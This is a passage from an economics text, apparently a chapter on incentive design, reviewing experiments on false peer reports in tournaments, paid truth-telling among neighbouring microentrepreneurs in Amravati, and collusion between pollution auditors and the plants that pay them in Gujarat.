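| Tournament, students' reports don't affect pay | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
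| Tournament, students' reports affect pay | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Under the piece rate, the students were slightly generous to each other. In the tournament where their reports affected pay, they undervalued each other's work by 2.0 envelopes on average. Rivalry does produce false peer reports, but the incentive to lie was not the only cause, since students undervalued their rivals' work by almost 1.0 envelope even in the tournament where reports had no effect on pay. Carpenter and colleagues interpret this smaller difference as an emotional response to competition and attribute a little under half of the total to it. That share is a rough estimate because the smaller difference is only weakly significant.

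The students also lied much less than self-interest would suggest. Of roughly 280 reports in the tournament where lying could benefit the reporter, only nine gave a rival a count of zero. The students aimed their false counts at the rivals most likely to beat them. A rival who had produced four more envelopes than the person counting was credited, on average, with a lead of three. False ratings of quality were more common than false counts, probably because a harsh opinion is easier to excuse than a wrong number. A principal may therefore get more honest answers by asking agents for facts that somebody could check than by asking for judgments.

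When students' reports affected pay, the tournament also yielded less work than the piece rate, and the work was of lower quality. Only 60% of the students in these sessions expected the others to report their output correctly. When Carpenter and colleagues control for these expectations, the tournament no longer has a separate negative effect on output. They conclude that people worked less because they expected others to misreport their work. This is plausible, but the students were asked about their expectations after they had worked and assessed each other. Someone who had worked little, or had just undercounted a rival's work, may have been more inclined to say that she expected others to undercount hers.

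A second laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, varied the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay. A wider gap increased both effort and sabotage, as Lazear's theory predicts. Participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage". This is consistent with the effect of explicit wording on lying, and in both cases changing the wording costs the principal nothing.

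### Paying neighbours to rank each other

Laboratory participants know each other slightly, if at all. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) studied 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, who often knew each other well. The researchers put them into 274 groups of about five neighbours and asked them to rank themselves and each other on income, assets, expected profits and other matters, including who would gain the most from a grant of \$100 (6,000 rupees). The researchers then gave grants to a third of the participants by lottery.

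The neighbours had useful information. The grant raised monthly profits or income by 9.4% of the grant's value on average, but by 24% to 30% for people their neighbours had ranked in the top third. However, the neighbours might not share this information honestly when it affected who received money.

Hussam and colleagues varied three conditions independently, which gave eight combinations.

- **Stakes.** Half the groups heard that the researchers would use the rankings only for research. The others heard that people with high rankings would get extra tickets in the lottery for the grants.
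- **Publicity.** Participants ranked each other behind a screen. In half the groups, they knew that their neighbours would see the rankings afterwards.
- **Payment.** Half the groups received payments for truthfulness, and the others received a fixed sum for their time.

In the 2020 version of the paper, the correlation between the rankings and the truth was 24% to 35% lower when grants were at stake. People favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. Because of the random assignment, neighbours in both groups were equally well informed on average, so the difference in accuracy comes from the conflict of interest.

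Payment roughly doubled the accuracy of what people reported about others, but did little for what they reported about themselves. According to *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who study poverty, payment more than doubled accuracy even when grants were at stake, while publicity doubled it only when nothing was at stake. Hussam and colleagues had foreseen why publicity might fail. Public rankings let neighbours hold a person to the truth, but they also let a cousin press for a favourable ranking.

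The researchers could not wait to see whose business grew before paying, so they scored each answer against the answers of others. Their method, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people for their own opinion and for a prediction of what others will say. It rewards opinions that are more common than others predicted. Suppose a neighbour predicts that 30% of the group will rank Asha first. People who sincerely rank her first take their own opinion as a sign that others have noticed the same qualities, so they expect the true share to be higher than 30% and expect to gain by saying what they think. Telling the truth is therefore a best reply when others are truthful, as in the side bets on easy and hard tasks.

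But the participants never saw this reasoning. The researchers judged the rule too complicated to explain, so they told people instead that reporting their true beliefs would earn them an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. The experiment therefore shows that people respond when a principal they trust says that honesty pays, but not that they would find the truthful equilibrium themselves, or stay in it if they discovered another. In an earlier experiment with a similar population, Rigol and Roth found that this method improved accuracy about as much as simply paying for answers that later proved correct.

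The researchers assigned payment separately from stakes and publicity, so those two conditions cannot explain its effect. But paid groups also had to predict their neighbours' answers, by dividing 20 coins among the possible rankings, and they answered fewer questions. Thinking about what others would say, or being less tired, may also have improved their answers. Still, payment made people less likely to favour relatives and close friends, which suggests that the money mattered, since neither of the other changes would obviously reduce favouritism.

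Two features of the design make the results less informative about a real grant programme. First, participants had little to gain from lying. The person ranked highest on a question received only one extra lottery ticket, on top of the 20 that everyone had. In a group of five with one grant, that ticket was worth about 48 rupees, less than the average reward for honesty. Participants didn't know how many tickets were at stake, so they may have imagined more. But if a ranking decided who received the whole 6,000 rupees, 100 rupees might not be enough to keep people honest. Second, everyone answered the question about who would gain most from a grant before hearing that any ranking could affect the lottery. The researchers therefore measured the effect of stakes on questions such as income and assets, checking the rankings against what each person had said about herself in an earlier survey.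 They did not measure how much stakes would distort the ranking that a lender would most want to use.

Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but found a coding error in the comparison between the neighbours' rankings and ordinary data such as age, education and business assets. After the correction, the ordinary data predict who will gain from a grant better than the rankings do, although combining the two generally works better than using either alone. Peer reports are therefore less valuable to a lender who already has good data. They are still cheap to collect, at about 40 rupees per loan including the payments for honesty, according to J-PAL.

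### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Unlike the businesses in Amravati, industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had professional auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment on this conflict of interest. The conflict resembles the collusion between supervisor and worker in Tirole's model, except that the plant doesn't need to make a secret payment, because an auditor who reports too much pollution can lose the client.

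Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. The clustering is itself a sign of falsification, because honest measurements would be unlikely to cluster there. It also shows that the auditors understated emissions only as much as their clients needed to appear compliant, much as the students understated a rival's lead by an envelope.

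The experiment in Gujarat changed how auditors were matched with plants, how they were paid and how others checked their readings. Auditors in the reformed system reported more truthfully and falsely described a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The more truthful reports led the plants to pollute less. This result matters most for the theory of moral hazard, because pollution is the hidden action. Similarly, participants in Carpenter and colleagues' tournament worked less when they faced the prospect of false reports.

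The comparison between reformed and unreformed audits measures the joint effect of these changes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment. Hussam and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that point, because it varied payment separately from stakes and publicity. A regulator might still want all the changes together. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the plant has no reason to measure carefully, like the employee on a flat wage in Rahman's restaurant example. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats a reading, can provide a reason. But with back-checks alone, the auditor would have to weigh the risk that the regulator might catch a false reading against the certainty that the client will notice an honest one.
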